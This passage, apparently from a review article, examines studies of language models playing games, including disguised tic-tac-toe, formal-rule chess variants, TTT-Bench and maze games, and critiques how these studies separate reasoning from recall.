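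According to the methods section, the researchers disabled the reasoning mode in the second condition, and each reply contained only an action. The models therefore lost both their thinking before the move and their notes from earlier moves. The appendix mentions only that the reasoning was removed from the record, which could be misread to mean that the models still reasoned before each move.

Those notes matter in a game with hidden rules. In one trace, DeepSeek V3.2 touched a gold object, died, and concluded that gold was probably an enemy, although the name had suggested treasure. A model with that trace in its record can read the conclusion later, but a model with only the observations and actions must work out the rule again from the same evidence on every turn, without writing anything down.

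Two further conditions would separate thinking from memory:

| | Earlier reasoning in the record | No earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before each move | 11–65% | not tested |
| Model answers at once | not tested | 13–31% |

The harness would fill the upper right cell by letting the model reason and then deleting the trace. It would fill the lower left by giving notes from another run to a model with reasoning turned off. The results are hard to predict because old reasoning can also do harm. Sinha and colleagues suggested that deleting earlier traces may protect a model from repeating its mistakes. In the video games, some Qwen models won a level and then replayed the same route on the next attempt, even when their notes mentioned a shorter one.

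### The same rules under other names

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the complete rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, written in a formal logic language, but changed the names in the rules. In the test with disguised names, the model reads the rules and a list of five moves, then writes out the resulting position. It doesn't have to choose good moves, so the test measures whether it can follow rules and keep track of a position. The table gives the percentage of positions each model got exactly right, with an example of how the word "cell" changes.

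| Model | Original names ("cell") | Random strings ("AoinIj6") | Numbered terms ("term12") | Unrelated words ("openvessel") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its correct answers in the disguised condition where it did best, and nearly all of them with unrelated words. The researchers describe the loss as mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings but not for GPT-OSS.

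Every model did worse with unrelated words than with random strings, so part of the loss with unrelated words comes from misleading names rather than the lack of helpful ones. The drop from the original names to random strings is probably the best estimate of how much the familiar names contribute. But that drop doesn't show that a model had memorised the games, because a word like "capture" helps a reader follow the rules even of a game they have never seen.

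For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the accuracy gap between original names and numbered terms grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. The researchers suggest that models struggle more to keep track over long sequences when the names aren't meaningful. But a small, constant loss of accuracy per move would produce a similar pattern. If a model gets each move right 97% of the time with the original names and 94% with numbered terms, the gap is 3 points after one move and about 20 after ten.

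In some mistakes, the models seem to have followed their expectations instead of the written rules. The description of a trading game called *farmers* accidentally omits two rules about goods that a player should lose after acquiring a different kind. The Gemini models predicted positions as if those rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. The model could evidently read the rules correctly, but it filled the gap with common sense when applying them.

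Other errors come from formatting rather than reasoning or recall. In a game called *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% and the smaller Flash model scored 100%. Pro had identified the right facts but repeatedly put brackets in the wrong place, and the harness scored those replies as zero.

The prompts also forbade explanations and required the reply to start with the answer. This probably hurt Llama most. It isn't a reasoning model, so it had to work out five moves without writing them down, while Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons in a separate trace. The differences between these models therefore partly reflect the prompt. Comparing original and disguised names within each model avoids this problem.

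### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

A model that can follow disguised rules may still choose bad moves. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested how well models choose moves, using a harness called PlyBench. The games, which included tic-tac-toe, were small enough for a program to calculate every best move. They wanted to know whether models make mistakes because they remember familiar positions badly or because they reason badly about the current position.

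In one disguise, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game as tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

A player who holds 2 and 7 wins by taking 6, which completes the right-hand column. Another disguise adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. A third turns the numbers into the lengths of jumps across a river 15 units wide.

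Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table gives the percentage of moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
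| Qwen3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises make little difference overall and that the errors come mainly from reasoning during play. The results for the stronger models support the first conclusion. But the river story raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's error rate from 4% to 30% and Qwen3.5's from 5% to 28%, which is a large effect in such a small game.

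The researchers also searched summaries of the reasoning traces for the name of the hidden game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 26% of its traces when the total was 30 and in 19% for the river story. Although these rates are similar, it played almost perfectly with the total of 30 and badly in the story, so failure to recognise the game can't be the main reason for its bad moves. A model may recognise a game without naming it, and Rada and Lisý accept that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

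It's also unclear which result would be evidence of recall. If a model remembers good moves, disguising the game should make it play worse, but if it remembers bad ones, the disguise should help. GPT-5 mini made fewer than half as many errors when tic-tac-toe was disguised as a number game with a total of 15 or 30 as it did in the ordinary version. Perhaps the familiar board prompted careless play from memory. It may also be easier to check whether three numbers add up to 15 than to check lines on a grid described in words.

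GPT-5 mini also reasoned for longer in the disguised games. It wrote 1,899 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe, 3,623 when the total was 15 and 4,625 when it was 30. Other results from the same study show that extra reasoning helps on the ordinary board:

| Effort | GPT-5 nano, optimal moves | Tokens per move | GPT-5 mini, optimal moves | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73.1% | 1,055 | 75.8% | 351 |
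| Medium | 84.3% | 3,527 | 88.7% | 763 |
| High | 88.0% | 7,248 | 92.2% | 1,899 |

Comparing effort levels gives better evidence about reasoning than the disguises do, because the game and the model stay the same. Both models improved by about 15 points from low to high effort, although the step from medium to high is small enough to be due to chance. The table also shows a problem with the disguise test. If a disguise makes a model think for longer, the extra thinking can hide the drop in score from losing familiar cues. A fairer test would give the model the same number of reasoning tokens in both versions of the game.

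Familiarity doesn't guarantee good play either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a program that evaluates moves by simulating thousands of random continuations. None of them won a game, and they made only about ten moves per game on average. The rules of Connect Four are as well known as those of tic-tac-toe, but a player has to look much further ahead.

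### New variants and a gap of 41 points

Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) invented variants of tic-tac-toe for *TTT-Bench*. One uses two grids that share a column, another uses the corners of two adjacent cubes, and in a third, players try to form small squares on a larger board. The benchmark has 412 questions, including some on ordinary tic-tac-toe. In each, the model is given the moves so far and must choose where to play next.

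On average, 26 open reasoning models scored 41 points lower on simple games than on MATH-500, the set of competition problems that Apple's team also used. Mishra and colleagues conclude that models that are good at hard mathematics reason poorly about simple games. But the models scored only 5 points lower on the games than on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics test, and they scored 9 points higher on ordinary tic-tac-toe than on the AIME. The size and direction of the gap depend on which tests are compared.

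Four of the models show why. The game score here is the average of the four games, in per cent.

| Model | Games | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.6 | 95.0 | 79.2 |
| s1.1-32B | 68.9 | 92.5 | 60.6 |
| EXAONE-Deep-2.4B | 51.8 | 91.6 | 52.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 17.7 | 87.4 | 40.6 |

MATH-500 is so easy for these models that their scores differ by less than 8 points, while their game scores differ by 55. The gap between a model's two scores therefore mostly reflects how weak it is at the games, and the average gap depends on how many small models the researchers included. A score of 70% on one test and 95% on another doesn't show that a model reasons worse in the first subject, because the first test may be harder. Mishra and colleagues describe the games as effortless for people, but they compare the models' game scores with their mathematics scores, not with the scores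 of human players. They also ran no condition without reasoning.

The invented games can't isolate the effect of recall either. Models did better at ordinary tic-tac-toe than at the variants, but this could be because they remembered the familiar game or because the variants have more positions to consider and more complicated winning lines. PlyBench avoids this problem by keeping every possible sequence of moves the same.

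The answer key makes the models look weaker than they are on some questions. When neither player can win on the next move, it accepts only forks, which are moves that create two threats at the same time. One published example uses an ordinary three-by-three grid with squares labelled A to I, row by row. Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and it is Alice's turn. The key accepts G or I and would mark D wrong. But D also wins, because it threatens to win at G, Bob must block there, and Alice then plays E, which threatens both F and I.

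The models scored lowest on fork questions in three of the four games, which Mishra and colleagues take as evidence of weak long-term strategy. On the double grid, QwQ-32B found 96% of both the immediate wins and the necessary blocks, but only 51% of the forks. Checking every position with a complete solver would show how many of the moves counted as mistakes were winning moves.

A correct answer can also come from faulty reasoning. In another published example, a model called LIMO chose the right square but concluded that the game would be a draw if the opponent defended well, even though the move forces a win. In the cube game, a model can plan well and still answer incorrectly. The answer key counts any four corners in the same plane as a winning set, including those on diagonal slices through the middle of a cube, so a model that considers only the faces will lose points for misreading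 the rule.

### Small models in mazes

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three maze games with five levels each, running the same weights with thinking on and off. The player wins each game by reaching an exit. In the second game, the exit stays locked until the player picks up a key. In the third, collecting keys and opening doors only adds points. The prompt explains the rules and shows the whole map at every turn, so the model doesn't have to discover the rules or remember the position. It mainly has to read the map and find a route.

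Thinking raised the share of games won from 7.8% to 43.3%, a more than fivefold increase. The paper reports this as an improvement of about 36%, meaning percentage points. The table gives the results by model size, in per cent. A run reaches an end if the model wins, loses or runs out of game time.

| Model | Won, thinking off | Won, thinking on | Reached an end, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
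| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.7 | 47.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.9 | 53.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.4 | 70.0 | 76.1 |

The three larger models gained 40 to 56 points. The smallest gained nothing and rarely finished a run. Overall, thinking lowered the share of completed runs from 98.6% to 59.7% and raised the average time per step from half a second to 86 seconds. The researchers report that models often got stuck in repetitive reasoning. The win rate with thinking could have been from 43% to 84%, depending on how the unfinished runs would have ended.

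Planning further ahead also helped. Averaged over runs with thinking on and off, the model won 17.8% of games when it chose one move per reply, 26.2% with five and 31.0% with ten. A longer plan may lead to a more coherent route, but it also requires fewer replies. If each reply has a 2% chance of failing, a 20-move route succeeds 67% of the time with one move per reply and 96% with ten. Longer plans work in these mazes because nothing else moves. If there were moving enemies, a ten-move plan could fail after the second move.

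The researchers ran each combination of settings only twice, but combining levels and settings gives about 180 runs per model in each mode, which is enough to establish the overall effect of thinking. Qwen3 8B won about 126 runs with thinking and 26 without. The sample is too small to establish small differences. Adding a structured description of causes and effects to the prompt improved the 8B model's win rate by 5.35% in relative terms, from about 74 wins to 78 in 180 runs, which could easily be chance.

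Jiwatode and colleagues also asked the models for the player's coordinates. Most answers were wrong, yet models that gave wrong coordinates could still win games. Naming a row and column is evidently different from knowing that there is a wall to the left, so asking for coordinates is a poor way to test whether a model can follow the position.

### Separating the parts of a game score

A player of an unfamiliar game must learn the rules, track the position and search for a good move, and may also recall something useful from a similar game. To measure one of these, an experimenter has to vary it while holding the others fixed.

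| Ability | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learning | whether the prompt states the rules | levels, number of attempts, notes in the record |
| State tracking | whether the model sees the current position or only the moves so far | rules, positions |
| Search | how many moves ahead the player must look | rules, size of the board |
| Recall | the names and appearance of the game | every possible sequence of moves, reasoning tokens |

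Botos and colleagues recommend such a test for rule learning, using games that show all the rules from the start. Their harness already has a prompt that supplies the true rules.

The experiments with formal rules give a rough measure of state tracking. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the result of a single move from a given position 95.6% of the time, and the result of five moves from the start of the game 73.4% of the time. Five independent predictions at 95.6% would all be right 80% of the time, so the accumulation of small errors could explain most of the drop.

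To find out which ability a reasoning trace improves, the experimenter also has to run each version with reasoning on and off. Suppose a model's win rates are as follows:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules stated | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Rules hidden | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

Reasoning adds 20 points more when the model has to discover the rules than when the rules are stated, which suggests that it helps the model learn the rules as well as choose moves. Comparing these gains works only if no score is close to 0 or 100%, since a model that already wins nearly every game with the rules stated has little room to improve. Invalid and unfinished replies should also be counted separately.
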